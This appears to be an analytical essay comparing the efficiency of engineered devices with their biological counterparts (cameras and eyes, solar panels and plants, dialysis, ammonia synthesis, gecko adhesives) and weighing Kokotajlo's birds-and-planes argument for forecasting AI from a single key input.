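On the same scale, ordinary film scores about 1 per cent or less. Early television tubes did much worse in dim light because noise in their amplifiers obscured the picture. The image orthicon, which Rose helped to design and RCA introduced in 1946, was about a hundred times as sensitive as its predecessors. It still performed worse than the eye in the dimmest scenes because of noise in its scanning beam.

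Under Rose's law, a wider lens or a longer exposure also improves an image, even if the detector is no better. A lens 50 mm wide collects about 50 times as much light as a dark-adapted pupil 7 mm wide. A fair comparison of two detectors must therefore use the same lens and exposure time for both.

### When machines matched the eye

With long exposures, film matched the eye very early. In 1883 the English astronomer Andrew Common photographed stars in the Orion nebula that nobody could see through the same telescope. The eye adds up light for a fraction of a second, but his exposures lasted up to about an hour, long enough to make up for film's low quantum efficiency.

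The photomultiplier, which RCA engineers developed in the mid-1930s, overtook the eye in efficiency. Light knocks electrons out of a coated surface, and a chain of metal plates turns each electron into a burst large enough to measure. The coating in an early RCA tube registered only about 0.4 per cent of photons. In 1936 the German physicist Paul Görlich announced a coating of antimony and caesium, which registered about 12 per cent of blue light. The new coating raised efficiency from under a tenth of the eye's 5 per cent to more than twice it, though the two coatings' figures are for different colours of light.

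Better coatings let photomultipliers roughly match single rods in the 1960s. In 1969, Bell Labs invented the charge-coupled device (CCD), a silicon chip that stores an image as packets of electric charge. By the end of the 1970s, engineers had made CCDs thin enough for light to enter from the back, and these chips registered more than half of the photons that reached them, ten times the share that the whole eye registers.

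Superconducting detectors are close to the limit of 100 per cent efficiency. They use a wire so thin and cold that a single photon briefly destroys its superconductivity, which produces a measurable pulse. Researchers in Moscow demonstrated one in 2001. American researchers reported an efficiency of 93 per cent in 2013 and 98 per cent in 2020, 3.4 times the figure for frog rods. Both records are for infrared light, which people cannot see, and the detectors need cooling to within a few degrees of absolute zero.

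The table gives two lags for each metric, in years. One is measured from the first surviving photograph, from about 1827, and the other from the photomultiplier, more than a century later, because both are reasonable starting points.

| Metric | Evolved performance | Parity | Lag from the first photograph | Lag from the first device of the winning kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faintest steady light, any exposure | human eye at the same telescope | by 1883 | at most 56 | at most 56 (photograph) |
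| Pictures per second | about 400, fastest flies | by 1904 | at most 77 | at most 16 (film camera, 1888) |
| Quantum efficiency, whole eye | about 5% | 1936 | 109 | about 2 (photomultiplier) |
| Smallest detectable flash | one photon, rods | 1940s | about 120 | about 10 (photomultiplier) |
| Quantum efficiency, rods | 29% | 1960s | about 140 | about 30 (photomultiplier) |
| Dark noise per area of detector | about 840 false signals a second per mm² | by the 1960s | at most about 140 | at most about 30 (photomultiplier) |

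The entry for pictures per second refers to Lucien Bull, who was photographing insects in Paris at 1,200 pictures a second by 1904. "Parity" in resolution depends more on the lens than on the detector, since a camera attached to a telescope records finer detail than any eye can see.

The dark noise entry is the monkey rod's rate multiplied by the 140,000 rods in each square millimetre where they are densest. A good photomultiplier at room temperature gives about one false signal a second per square millimetre, hundreds of times fewer than the retina. This conflicts with a remark by Alipasha Vaziri, who led the 2016 experiment. He said in Laser Focus World's *Humans can detect single photons* that any man-made detector "would need to be cooled and isolated from noise" to behave like the eye, which is fair for silicon cameras. In 2022 physicists looking for dark matter ran a cooled superconducting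 detector that gave one false signal every two days, about a thousandth of the rate of a single rod.

*Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* claims that the eye compares easily with today's best man-made detectors. On the metrics for detecting single photons, however, man-made detectors had surpassed the eye decades earlier. But a photomultiplier doesn't form an image, because it is one large receptor, while the eye has more than 100 million small ones.

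### The eye as a complete camera

Skorka and Joseph (2011), in *Toward a digital camera to rival the human eye*, compared the eye with 24 image sensors, assuming an ideal lens for each. They measured power use, field of view, resolution in space and time, and several properties of signal and noise. They scored each sensor only by its shortfall on its weakest metric. The sensors fell short of the eye by 1.6 to 4.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 40 to about 30,000. The weakest metric was most often dynamic range or performance in the dark.

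Skorka and Joseph suggested the gap might come from how chips are built. The retina has several layers of cells, while most sensors of the time had all their circuits side by side on one flat surface. They recommended stacking the circuits vertically, and manufacturers have since widely adopted stacked chips, including in phone cameras.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used the same comparison to estimate how much worse cameras perform than the eye for the same power. He picked the most balanced of the 24 sensors, a CCD made by Atmel in 2003. It used about ten times as much power as the eye, had a tenth of the eye's temporal resolution and was about a hundred times less precise. Multiplied together, these shortfalls put it four to five orders of magnitude behind the eye. Most of the other cameras were about six orders of magnitude behind.

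Christiano distrusted this result because he thought the measurements overstated the eye's performance. The figure for the dimmest usable light was the level at which people stop recognising colours, but vision probably loses sharpness and speed before the light gets that dim. The figure for resolution came from the centre of the visual field, and most of the field is far blurrier. The tests of speed used coarse patterns, so they didn't show that the eye can see fine detail and rapid flicker together. He therefore reduced the estimate of the Atmel sensor's shortfall to three or four orders of magnitude, and his best guess for light detectors in general was about three.

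He also roughly compared manufacturing costs. A $15 phone camera is worth 300 kilowatt-hours of electricity at 5 cents each, while the tissue in an eye contains perhaps 0.005 kilowatt-hours. After adjusting for the camera's fewer pixels, the eye is ahead by nearly six orders of magnitude. However, the camera's price includes wages, research and profit, while the figure for the eye includes only food energy.

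### Whether the shortfalls can be multiplied

Multiplying the shortfalls is reasonable when engineers can make up for one by using proportionally more of something else. Suppose a camera takes a tenth as many pictures per second as the eye and uses ten times as much power. Ten such cameras taking turns would match the eye's speed but use 10 × 10 = 100 times its power.

The method overstates the shortfall when two metrics measure the same defect. Dynamic range is the brightest usable light divided by the dimmest. If a camera handles bright light as well as the eye does but needs 100 times as much light to detect anything, its dynamic range is also 100 times worse. Multiplying the two shortfalls counts a single hundredfold defect as a 10,000-fold one. Most of the 24 sensors did worst on these two metrics, so anyone who multiplies all the columns is likely to make this mistake.

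The eye also never achieves all of its best values at once. In daylight a person can separate details about one sixtieth of a degree apart and notice flicker up to about 60 times a second. Near the dim limit that Christiano criticised, the figures are closer to a sixth of a degree and 15 times a second. An imaginary eye that kept its daylight sharpness and speed in near-darkness would resolve ten times as much detail in each direction as a real eye and be four times as fast, a combined factor of 400, or 2.6 orders of magnitude. This factor accounts for most of the discount from six orders to three. If the score uses resolution along a line instead of over an area, the factor is only 40.

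Multiplication can understate the gap as well as exaggerate it. Averaging pictures reduces random noise only by the square root of their number, so a camera with ten times too much noise needs 100 pictures to make up for it. A simple product would count that shortfall as a factor of ten. Christiano's three orders of magnitude could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

Scoring by the weakest metric avoids double counting but ignores the other metrics, so a camera ten times worse than the eye on seven metrics gets the same score as one that is ten times worse on only one. A better method would fix the brightness of the scene, the contrast, the detail and the frame rate, then compare the power each detector needs. Rose's law already gives the trade-offs between most of these.

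### Newer cameras and their power use

The human retina probably uses about 10 milliwatts. It weighs roughly 0.3 grams. The same mass of average brain tissue would use about 4 milliwatts, but retinal tissue uses more energy per gram.

Cameras can now make pictures by counting individual photons. In 2022 engineers at Canon described a million-pixel chip that used 0.37 watts and had a dynamic range of 143 decibels, or about 14 million to one. In 2025 Canon announced a version with 2.1 million pixels and a range of 156 decibels, or about 60 million to one. The eye covers a wider range, about a billion to one according to Tinsley and colleagues, but only by adjusting its sensitivity. Full adjustment to the dark takes more than half an hour. A camera can also adjust, by changing its exposure from 1/8,000 of a second to 30 seconds, which increases the light it collects by a factor of 240,000, in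 addition to the sensor's own range.

Event-based cameras save power with a method copied from the retina, in which each pixel sends a signal only when the light falling on it changes. A still scene therefore produces almost no data. The French company Prophesee sells such a sensor, released in 2023, with about 100,000 pixels. The company says it runs on a few milliwatts and can drop to a few hundredths of a milliwatt until something moves. That is within the range of the retina's power use, but the sensor has a thousandth as many light receptors as an eye.

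How a chip's power use per pixel compares with the eye's depends on what counts as a pixel in the eye. Canon's 2022 chip used 370 nanowatts per pixel. Dividing the retina's 10 milliwatts among 100 million receptors gives 0.1 nanowatts each, so the chip used about 3,700 times as much. But the retina combines the signals from its receptors before sending them to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres. Dividing the power among those fibres gives 10 nanowatts each, and the chip used only 37 times as much. If the event-based sensor draws 3 milliwatts, each of its pixels uses about 300 times as much power as a receptor and three times as much as a nerve fibre's share.

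## How large the efficiency gap is across other problems, and how long it lasts

Paul Christiano's comparison of cameras with eyes is part of an informal survey from about 2018, which also covers artificial organs, solar power, energy storage, computing and movement. He concluded that engineered devices typically need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as living things for the same performance. He estimated that the gap in manufacturing cost was larger by another factor of roughly 100 to 10,000. He found the gaps surprisingly small and consistent.

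The entries don't support a single typical figure for the efficiency gap, though one would be very useful to forecasters. Some of the gaps disappear when recalculated with better inputs, and one isn't based on any calculation.

### Christiano's survey and its method

Christiano compared energy use in operation by dividing the power a device uses by the power the organ uses. For manufacturing, he converted the device's price into energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour and compared that with the food energy in the tissue, usually 1 to 1.5 kilocalories per gram. As with the phone camera, this method counts all spending on the machine but only energy for the body, and Christiano thought it might favor evolution by up to a factor of ten.

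The table lists his figures for how many orders of magnitude worse the machines are, alongside recalculated figures for the same entries.

| Device | Metric | Christiano's table | Reworked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | running energy | 3 | 2.2–2.4 |
| Artificial heart | running energy | 1–2 | about 0 |
| Solar power | efficiency | 1 better | about 1 better |
| Solar power | payback period | 4 | 2.3–3.0 |
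| Chemical energy storage | payback period | 2 | 3.2 |
| Graphics processor | calculations per watt | 1–2 | 1.5, his own best guess |
| Graphics processor | manufacturing energy | 4 | 5 in his own text |
| Photodetector | overall performance for its power | 3–4 | 3, his own best guess |
| Locomotion | running energy | 2 | about 0 for flight |

Christiano's sample was not random, and he said a more representative one would be worth having. He noted that for many organs a hundredfold loss of efficiency would make an artificial version useless, so nobody had tried to build one. The sample therefore probably omits the largest gaps. It also omits tasks on which machines are far ahead, such as sending signals over long distances, where a telegraph wire easily beats a nerve.

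### Organs, stored energy and movement

A dialysis machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. It draws two to three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which Christiano averaged to 170 watts, about twice what the whole human body uses. He estimated that the kidneys use 0.5 watts because they make up about 0.5 per cent of the body's mass. By these figures, the machine uses 340 times as much power as the kidneys, a gap of 2.5 orders of magnitude, which the table rounds up to three.

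The 0.5-watt figure for the kidneys is much too low, because they are among the most active tissues in the body. At rest they use about 440 kilocalories per kilogram a day, or roughly 6 watts for a pair weighing 0.3 kg. By that measure, a dialysis machine uses 27 times as much power as the kidneys. But dialysis replaces only about 10 to 15 per cent of the filtering that healthy kidneys do, and a machine that did all of it at the same efficiency would use 180 to 270 times as much power as they do. Christiano's answer was roughly right because underestimating the kidneys' power use nearly offset the error of treating dialysis as a full replacement for them.

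For the heart, Christiano compared a 6 kg external pump with a 0.3 kg organ, and guessed that an artificial heart draws "much less than 50 watts" against 2.5 for the real one. A resting heart actually uses about 6 to 9 watts of chemical energy. The HeartMate 3, a pump that takes over the work of the left ventricle, weighs 200 grams and draws about 5 watts to move a normal resting flow of blood. The left ventricle does most of the heart's work, so the pump and the heart use about the same power. The patient still has to wear a controller and batteries that together weigh several times as much as a heart. For artificial lungs, Christiano gave only "a few" orders of magnitude, and he left them out of his table.

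For chemical energy storage, Christiano compared a factory that turns electricity into liquefied natural gas with a liver turning sugar into fat. He estimated that the factory would have to run for about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as it took to build, and the liver for 12. The ratio is about 1,700, or 3.2 orders of magnitude, but he gave the gap as three orders in his text and two in his table. He may have subtracted one order for the bias in using prices, though he made no such deduction for solar power. The 12 hours also depends on what he called a wild guess, that a fifth of the liver's machinery is used to make fat. If the whole liver were needed, the figure would be 60 hours and the gap 2.5 orders.

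Christiano gives no derivation for the locomotion entry. Under that heading he listed things he would like to look at, such as the size of the smallest drone and the weight of a robot arm, none of which measures the energy used in moving. The measurements of flight and swimming point to a much smaller gap, from rough equality for large aircraft to a factor of about three to ten for robotic fish and insect-sized robots.

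Christiano's six entries on running efficiency have a midpoint just under two orders of magnitude worse than evolution. With the reworked figures, the midpoint falls to less than one order of magnitude. Six entries are far too few to establish a typical value, and they range from ten times better than evolution to a thousand times worse.

### Solar cells against photosynthesis

Solar power is the one entry where Christiano found engineers ahead, and its record is long enough to show when they pulled ahead. The American inventor Charles Fritts made the first solar cells from selenium in 1883 and hoped they would compete with Edison's coal-fired power plants. According to APS's *April 25, 1954* (2009), the cells converted less than 1 per cent of sunlight into electricity. *Photovoltaic Materials* reports that half a century later, selenium or copper oxide cells still rarely exceeded 1 per cent.

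Progress came from replacing selenium with silicon. In 1940 Russell Ohl, a researcher at Bell Labs, noticed that a cracked piece of silicon produced a current in the light. The crack marked a boundary between regions with different impurities, and the electric field at such a boundary drives a solar cell. Ohl's cell was about 1 per cent efficient. In 1954 three of his colleagues, who had been looking for a way to power telephone equipment in humid places, demonstrated one that reached 6 per cent. Selenium cells did not reach 6 per cent until Todorov, Singh and colleagues (2017) reported 6.5 per cent in *Ultrathin high band gap solar cells with improved efficiencies*.

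The record for a large silicon cell is now 28.1 per cent, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). The record is 35.5 per cent for cells that add a layer of perovskite, a second light-absorbing material, on top of the silicon, according to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026). Other types of cell have reached 47.6 per cent under concentrated sunlight.

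Plants have no single figure to compare with these. Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, collected several:

| Photosynthesis | Share of sunlight stored |
|---|---|
| Crops, over a year | typically 1% at most |
| Microalgae in tanks, over a year | 3% |
| C3 plants such as wheat, in rapid growth | 3.5% |
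| C4 plants such as maize, in rapid growth | 4.3% |
| Microalgae in bubbled tanks, short-term | perhaps 5–7% |

*Improving crop yield potential* gives values in between for crops in favourable conditions, about 2 per cent for C3 plants and 3 per cent for C4.

The silicon cell of 1954 was more efficient than every plant in the table and fell within the range for the best algae. Parity therefore came 71 years after the first selenium cell, or 14 years after Ohl's silicon cell. Selenium cells improved very little in their first fifty years, so most of the 71-year lag was the time it took to find a better material.

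However, a plant stores energy and a solar cell doesn't. Blankenship and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the cells power an electrolyser, a device that splits water to make hydrogen fuel. The energy needed to split water is almost the same as the energy that photosynthesis stores, so the comparison is close. They multiplied three numbers:

0.18 (panel) × 0.95 (average over a year) × 0.80 (electrolyser) ≈ 14 per cent

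Mismatched voltages between panel and electrolyser could waste another 20 to 30 per cent of the energy, leaving an efficiency of 10 to 11 per cent. That was still about ten times the efficiency of a crop over a year. With the same losses, the 6 per cent cell of 1954 would have been about 3.4 per cent efficient, enough to beat crops over a year but only to match a C3 plant in rapid growth. Engineers needed a cell of about 12 per cent to match the best algae, and they had one by 1960. A fair comparison therefore delays parity by no more than six years.

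The best commercial silicon panels are just under 25 per cent efficient, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026). With the same losses, they would store 13 to 15 per cent of the energy in sunlight.

Blankenship and colleagues give several reasons why plants use sunlight inefficiently. Their pigments use only about half of the energy in sunlight. Photosynthesis also needs two light-driven steps in series, and both absorb the same colours, which cuts efficiency nearly in half compared with a design that divided the spectrum between them. Some of the chemistry came from ancestors that did not use light. Known losses limit the efficiency of C3 plants to 4.6 per cent and that of C4 plants to 6.0 per cent. Selection in the wild also favours plants that outcompete their neighbours, even if the stand captures less light.

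### How long a panel takes to repay its energy

Solar panels do much worse than the fastest-growing plants on energy payback time, the time a system takes to generate the energy used to make it. Christiano estimated the panels' payback time from an installed price of $1 per watt. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, a panel takes 20,000 hours of full sun to generate that much value, or 4,000 days at five hours a day. For plants, he used the time they take to double their mass, which is half a day for the fastest-growing water plants. By this estimate, the panels take 8,000 times as long.

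Researchers have measured the energy directly. The *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, gives an energy payback time of 1.1 years for European-made systems in northern Europe and 0.9 years in the south, about a tenth of Christiano's figure. Its definition shortens the payback time by counting each unit of solar electricity as the fuel energy that a power station of 35 per cent efficiency would have used to make it. Without that conversion, a payback time of one year becomes 2.9 years.

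The plants are also slower than Christiano assumed. Duckweeds, tiny floating plants among the fastest-growing known, take 24 to 48 hours to double their mass under the best conditions, according to *Comparative Transcriptomic and Physiological Profiling Reveals Species-Associated Differences Across Five Duckweed Species*. Panels therefore take 180 to 1,000 times as long as duckweed to repay their energy. The gap would be much smaller for a field crop that needs a whole season to grow.

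Engineers have been closing this gap slowly. Louwen, van Sark and colleagues (2016), in *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance*, reviewed 40 studies and found that the time a solar system takes to generate the energy used to make it fell from around five years in 1992 to about one. The energy needed to make a system fell by 12 to 13 per cent each time the world's installed capacity doubled. At that rate, cutting the time to even 1/180 of today's would take 38 more doublings, but panels would cover the whole surface of the Earth after about 16, so matching duckweed would require a different way of making solar collectors.

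Solar capacity grew by 45 per cent a year from 1975 to 2015, so factories kept using energy to make new panels before the old ones had generated as much as it took to make them. Louwen and colleagues estimate that by about 2011, 57 years after the Bell Labs cell, solar power as a whole had probably generated as much energy as it had consumed.

### Why prices are a poor measure of energy

Solar panels also test Christiano's price conversion, because both their price and their energy payback time are known. His method gave a payback time of 11 years for a system costing $1 per watt. Large installations cost an average of €617 per kilowatt in 2023, which gives about seven years. Panels alone sold for $0.13 per watt in 2024, which gives 1.4 years. Over roughly the same period, the measured payback time stayed near one year. Fraunhofer ISE finds that each doubling of production cuts the price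 of panels by 25.7 per cent but the energy payback time by only 12.8 per cent, so any gap inferred from prices will seem to close faster than it does.

Christiano's estimate that a panel takes about a million times as much energy to make as a leaf also contains errors. He assumed that ten square metres of rice leaf weigh 40 grams, but his own figure of 20 to 50 grams per square metre gives 200 to 500. He then used the food energy of fresh spinach, about 0.2 kilocalories per gram, but leaf mass per area normally means dry mass, which contains about 4 kilocalories per gram. Ten square metres of leaf therefore contain roughly 1 to 2.3 kilowatt-hours, not 0.01. A one-year energy payback implies that the same area of panel takes about 7,000 kilowatt-hours of fuel to make, not his 40,000. These corrections reduce the gap from more than six orders of magnitude to between 3.5 and 3.9.

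The correction also resolves a discrepancy that puzzled him. His figures implied that a leaf should capture the energy it took to build in about a minute, hundreds of times faster than any plant grows. At 4 per cent efficiency, the corrected time is two to six hours of full sun, which fits a doubling time of a day or so.

His weight comparison errs in the other direction and understates how much lighter leaves are. He concluded that they were 50 times lighter than panels because he assumed a standard 60-cell panel covers ten square metres, when it covers about 1.5. Fraunhofer ISE puts a panel's weight at 11.6 kg per square metre, 230 to 580 times that of a rice leaf. Glass makes up more than two thirds of that weight, and the silicon cells only about 310 grams.

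Evolution's lead still looks most secure in manufacturing. Animals and plants assemble intricate structures at the scale of a cell using little more than the energy in the raw materials, and factories can do that cheaply only for a few products. But Christiano's estimate that evolution's lead in manufacturing is "typically" six orders of magnitude is based mostly on prices.

### Nitrogen fixation

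Plants need nitrogen but cannot use it as it occurs in the air, where strong bonds hold the atoms in pairs. Some bacteria can break those bonds and make ammonia, and many of them live in nodules on the roots of peas, beans and clover. The chemical industry makes ammonia with the Haber–Bosch process, which combines nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst at high temperature and pressure. The first factory to use the process opened at Oppau in Germany in 1913.

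That factory used about 100 gigajoules (GJ) of energy per tonne of ammonia and got its hydrogen from coke. Plants running on natural gas needed about 50 in the 1950s, and the best reached about 28 by the end of the century. That is an improvement of about 1.5 per cent a year. This rate cannot continue for long, because the ammonia itself contains about 19 GJ per tonne.

The bacteria's cost follows from the chemistry of their enzyme, nitrogenase:

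1. To turn one nitrogen molecule into two of ammonia, the enzyme uses at least 16 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and eight electrons.
2. A molecule of glucose can supply about 30 ATP or 24 electrons, so the reaction takes 16/30 + 8/24, or about 0.87 molecules of glucose.
3. Glucose releases 2,805 kilojoules per mole when burned, so fixing a mole of nitrogen costs about 2,430 kilojoules.
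4. A mole of nitrogen makes 34 grams of ammonia, which gives about 71 GJ per tonne.

A real nodule also needs energy to grow and maintain itself. In measurements on legumes, the total is around six grams of carbon for each gram of nitrogen fixed, or about 190 GJ per tonne of ammonia.

The efficiency lag depends on whether the benchmark is the nodule or the ideal bacterium. The 1913 factory used about half as much energy as a nodule, so by that standard there was no lag. It used 1.4 times as much as the ideal bacterium, which industry matched around 1950, after some 40 years. Norwegian engineers had begun fixing nitrogen commercially with electric arcs in 1905, using the equivalent of about 200 GJ per tonne, roughly as much as the nodule.

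A fair comparison with a factory has to count the enzyme's electrons as well as its ATP, because the electrons do the job that hydrogen does in the factory, and most of a modern plant's 28 GJ per tonne goes into hydrogen. The ATP alone comes to about 24 GJ per tonne, which makes the enzyme look better than any factory. The bacteria's one clear advantage is that they work at the temperature and pressure of ordinary soil, so a farmer who grows clover needs no factory to make the fertiliser and no lorry to deliver it.

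### Gecko feet

For adhesives that imitate the gecko, the starting event can be the date when scientists understood how the animal grips. Aristotle noted that geckos can run down a tree head first, but nobody could copy the grip without knowing how it worked. In 2000 Kellar Autumn and his colleagues measured the grip of a single hair from a gecko's toe, and in 2002 they showed that the hairs hold on by van der Waals forces, the weak attraction between any two surfaces that are close enough together. The hairs' shape and size therefore mattered more than their chemistry, so engineers could try other materials.

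A gecko's front feet resist a sideways pull of about 9 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²). In 2003 physicists in Manchester made a plastic tape covered in tiny hairs that held 3 N/cm², though they pulled it straight off the surface, which is a harder test. An American group reached 36 N/cm² sideways with carbon nanotubes in 2007, and another reached about 100 N/cm² in 2008. Engineers thus matched the gecko about five years after researchers explained how its feet stick, and more than 2,300 years after Aristotle wrote about its climbing.

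The benchmark behind those dates is less secure than it looks, because a small patch of adhesive can hold more per unit area than a whole foot. A gecko has about 14,000 hairs on each square millimetre of toe pad, and if all of them gripped as well as the best-placed single hair in Autumn's test, the pad would hold about 280 N/cm². A whole foot holds a thirtieth of that, because most of the hairs never make good contact at once. The 2008 result came from a patch of nanotubes only four millimetres across, so it had a similar advantage over a foot. In 2014, engineers at Stanford University scaled up a gecko-like adhesive so that a 70 kg person could climb glass. Each hand-sized pad carried about 5 N/cm², though that was a working load and not a maximum.

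Strength alone would also be the wrong measure, since ordinary glue has long held more weight than a gecko can. Gecko feet are remarkable because they grip without glue, let go in milliseconds and clean themselves as the animal walks. The first plastic tape made to imitate them lost its grip after a few uses.

### How long the efficiency gaps lasted

Engineers were efficient early when they could do the work in one large installation with plenty of heat, pressure or electricity, as in making ammonia. They remain furthest behind on cameras, artificial kidneys and the energy needed to build a solar collector. In all three, the living version is made of vast numbers of tiny parts that build themselves. This pattern is tentative because there are so few cases, and computing could fit either description.

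The completed lags run from nothing to about 80 years, and one of the unfinished ones has already lasted more than 70.

| Design problem | Energy use at parity, relative to evolution | Efficiency lag | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing nitrogen, against a root nodule | about half | none | ahead from the start |
| Fixing nitrogen, against an ideal bacterium | 1.4 times | about 40 years | ahead |
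| Slow travel under water, against a marine mammal | about a quarter, in the vehicles measured | none known | ahead |
| Converting sunlight | efficiency is itself the metric | none, by definition | ahead since the 1950s |
| Flying, against an albatross in still air | about 8 times, at parity in speed | roughly 30–80 years | about level |
| Pumping blood at rest | not known | not known | about level |
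| Repaying the energy used to build a solar collector | not known for 1954 | over 70 years so far | still behind, 180–1,000 times |
| Filtering blood | parity not reached | not yet begun | still behind, about 200 times |
| Seeing, as a complete camera | parity not reached | not yet begun | still behind, perhaps 1,000 times |
| Gripping a smooth wall | no energy needed to hold on | does not apply | ahead on small patches |

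## Whether one key input fixes the date of parity

Aeroplanes flew faster than birds while using far more energy, so engineers don't need evolution's efficiency to match its performance. Daniel Kokotajlo went further in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), arguing that a forecaster can estimate when a machine will arrive by tracking one input and ignoring most of what is still not understood about the animal. For flight, that input was engine power per unit of weight. He thinks the size of a neural network and the length of its training may play the same role for AI.

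### The argument from birds and planes

Kokotajlo imagines two forecasters in the late 1800s. Shorty expects a flying machine within a few years of engines beating bird muscle in power for their weight. Longs replies that nobody knows what the important variables are. Birds soar for miles without flapping and steer without crashing, and no one can explain how. Evolution also needed billions of generations to produce them. Shorty's case runs as follows:

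1. A flying machine has to lift its own engine, so the key variable is the engine's power divided by its weight.
2. People first flew at about the time when engines matched bird muscle on that ratio.
3. Surplus power makes the design problem easier. With engines 100 times as powerful for their weight, a crude machine would fly, and its builders would need fewer insights.
4. Evolution produces intricate, efficient designs even where a crude one would do the job.
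5. The unexplained features of birds were therefore almost no evidence that flight was far off.

The last step is a point about probability. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is likelier under the first. Here the two likelihoods are about equal:

P(birds are intricate | flight is easy to engineer) ≈ P(birds are intricate | flight is hard to engineer)

Kokotajlo makes the same claim about the brain. Even if a simple network ten times the brain's size could do everything the brain does, evolution would still have produced the brain we have, because a larger one uses more energy and needs a longer childhood, which gives the animal more chances to die before it breeds. Selection already acts on millions of individuals, so clever refinements take little extra effort to find. Some of the brain's complexity may make the animal want to reproduce without adding to its abilities.

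Kokotajlo allows that an objection based on some feature of the animal could succeed, but it must show that the machine needs the feature and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough of the key input. His example is that people learn from far less data than neural networks do. A critic could argue that running a company or leading an army offers too few examples for a neural network to learn from, and that decades of work have not closed the gap. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but is not yet persuaded. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly about birds' energy efficiency or their control in the air, and would have been wrong about both.

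The probability argument is sound for intricacy in general. It is weaker for a feature that engineers have already tried to do without, because machines that failed without the feature are some evidence that it is needed, whereas our difficulty in understanding a bird is not. Engineers had some expensive failures of this kind to learn from by the end of 1903.

### How good the engine data are

Kokotajlo had the idea before he had any numbers. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the power-to-weight ratio of the Wright brothers' engine and found that it was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect data on other engines and plot their ratios by date. The ratios rose over time and reached the level of bird muscle around the time of the first flight.

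He counts these as two successful predictions, but the plot added little to the first. Once he knew that the Wright engine was near the line, almost any set of steadily improving engines would have crossed it at about the same date. If anything was surprising, it was that people didn't have to wait decades longer for a machine that could use such an engine.

The data also have gaps, most of which Kokotajlo admits. Nanjajjar concentrated on engines from before 1910 and could not find the power or weight of many of them. For most of the steam engines, he had only the weight of the whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses that half of that weight was not engine, which would double those engines' power per kilogram. The line for bird muscle comes from a single species. Kokotajlo thinks an error of a factor of two either way would not change the overall result, but the uncertainty is probably larger,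 since flight muscle delivers roughly 100 watts per kilogram in cruising birds and almost 400 in a quail taking off.

### Maxim, Langley and the Wrights

The engines of the people who were trying to fly make a better test than locomotives.

| Power plant | Power | Weight | Watts per kg | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiram Maxim's steam plant, 1894 | about 360 hp | roughly 1,800–2,900 lb with boiler | 200–330 | lifted off its track, then crashed |
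| Samuel Langley's small steam plant, 1894 | 1.1 hp | 6.4 lb | 280 | led to uncrewed models that flew in 1896 |
| Wright engine, 1903 | 12 hp | 180 lb | 110 | flew with a pilot |
| Langley's petrol engine, 1903 | 52 hp | about 126 lb | 680 | crashed twice with a pilot |

The Wrights flew with the worst engine of the four. Its figures come from the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company's *1903 Engine*, and those of the small steam plant come from *The “Air-Runners”*, a history of Langley's models. The figures for Maxim's engine are approximate because its weight depends on how much of the boiler, water and pumps one counts.

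Maxim, an American-born inventor working in England, ran his huge flying machine along a track with guard rails to hold it down. In July 1894, with three people aboard, it lifted hard enough to break one of the rails, and he shut off the steam. He had enough power to leave the ground nine years before the Wrights flew, but no tested way to control the machine in the air.

Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had the best engine in the world. Stephen Balzer, a New York car builder, made the original as a rotary, in which the whole engine spins around its shaft, but according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly*, he had a terrible time getting it to work. Langley's assistant Charles Manly rebuilt it with fixed cylinders and water cooling. Google Arts & Culture says the rebuilt engine weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, which no other engine beat until 1906, and could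 run for up to ten hours. The Wright engine weighed 15 pounds per horsepower, about six times as much. The two figures may not include the same accessories, but even if a radiator and water doubled the weight of Manly's engine, it would still weigh only about a third as much per horsepower as the Wright engine.

The aircraft built around the engine still failed twice, with Manly aboard both times. According to Monash University, it caught on its launching gear and fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903, then collapsed in mid-air on 8 December. The Wrights flew nine days later. Grand Prix Engines' *Note 28* attributes the failures to a weak structure, not the engine. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which draws on the National Air and Space Museum, attributes them to Langley's decision simply to enlarge his models, whose aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a full-sized machine.

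Neither launch lasted long enough to show whether Manly could have steered, but later trials suggest he could not. In 1914 the aircraft maker Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting the Wrights over patents, rebuilt Langley's machine and put it on floats. Even with a newer 80-horsepower engine, its pilots could not turn more than a few degrees, according to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, an enthusiasts' group that is hardly neutral. The Wrights' second machine made four complete turns of its field on 18 horsepower. By the group's figures, Langley's original engine gave only about 35 horsepower by 1914, too little to keep the rebuilt machine flying at 1,170 pounds. Each horsepower had to carry 33 pounds, or about 38 if that weight left out the pilot. The Wrights' first machine carried about 62 pounds for each of its 12 horsepower, so its wings and propellers used power at least 1.6 times as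 effectively.

### How far power can replace insight

The physics of level flight shows how far surplus power can make up for a bad design. An aircraft of mass m flying at speed v must spend m × g × v ÷ (L/D) on overcoming drag, where L/D is its glide ratio. If its propellers turn a share p of the engine's power into useful work, and the engine makes up a share f of the total mass, then the engine needs

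power ÷ engine mass = g × v ÷ (L/D × p × f)

The Wright Flyer had an airspeed of about 14 metres per second, and its engine made up about 24 per cent of the total mass with a pilot. The engine produced 110 watts per kilogram, so the glide ratio multiplied by the propeller efficiency (L/D × p) had to be at least 5. A glide ratio of 7 and a propeller efficiency of 75 per cent would be just enough. A builder with a glide ratio of only 4 and an efficiency of 50 per cent would need about 285 watts per kilogram, which was within the range of Maxim's plant. With an engine as powerful for its weight as Manly's, and the same speed and mass share, L/D × p could have been as low as 0.8.

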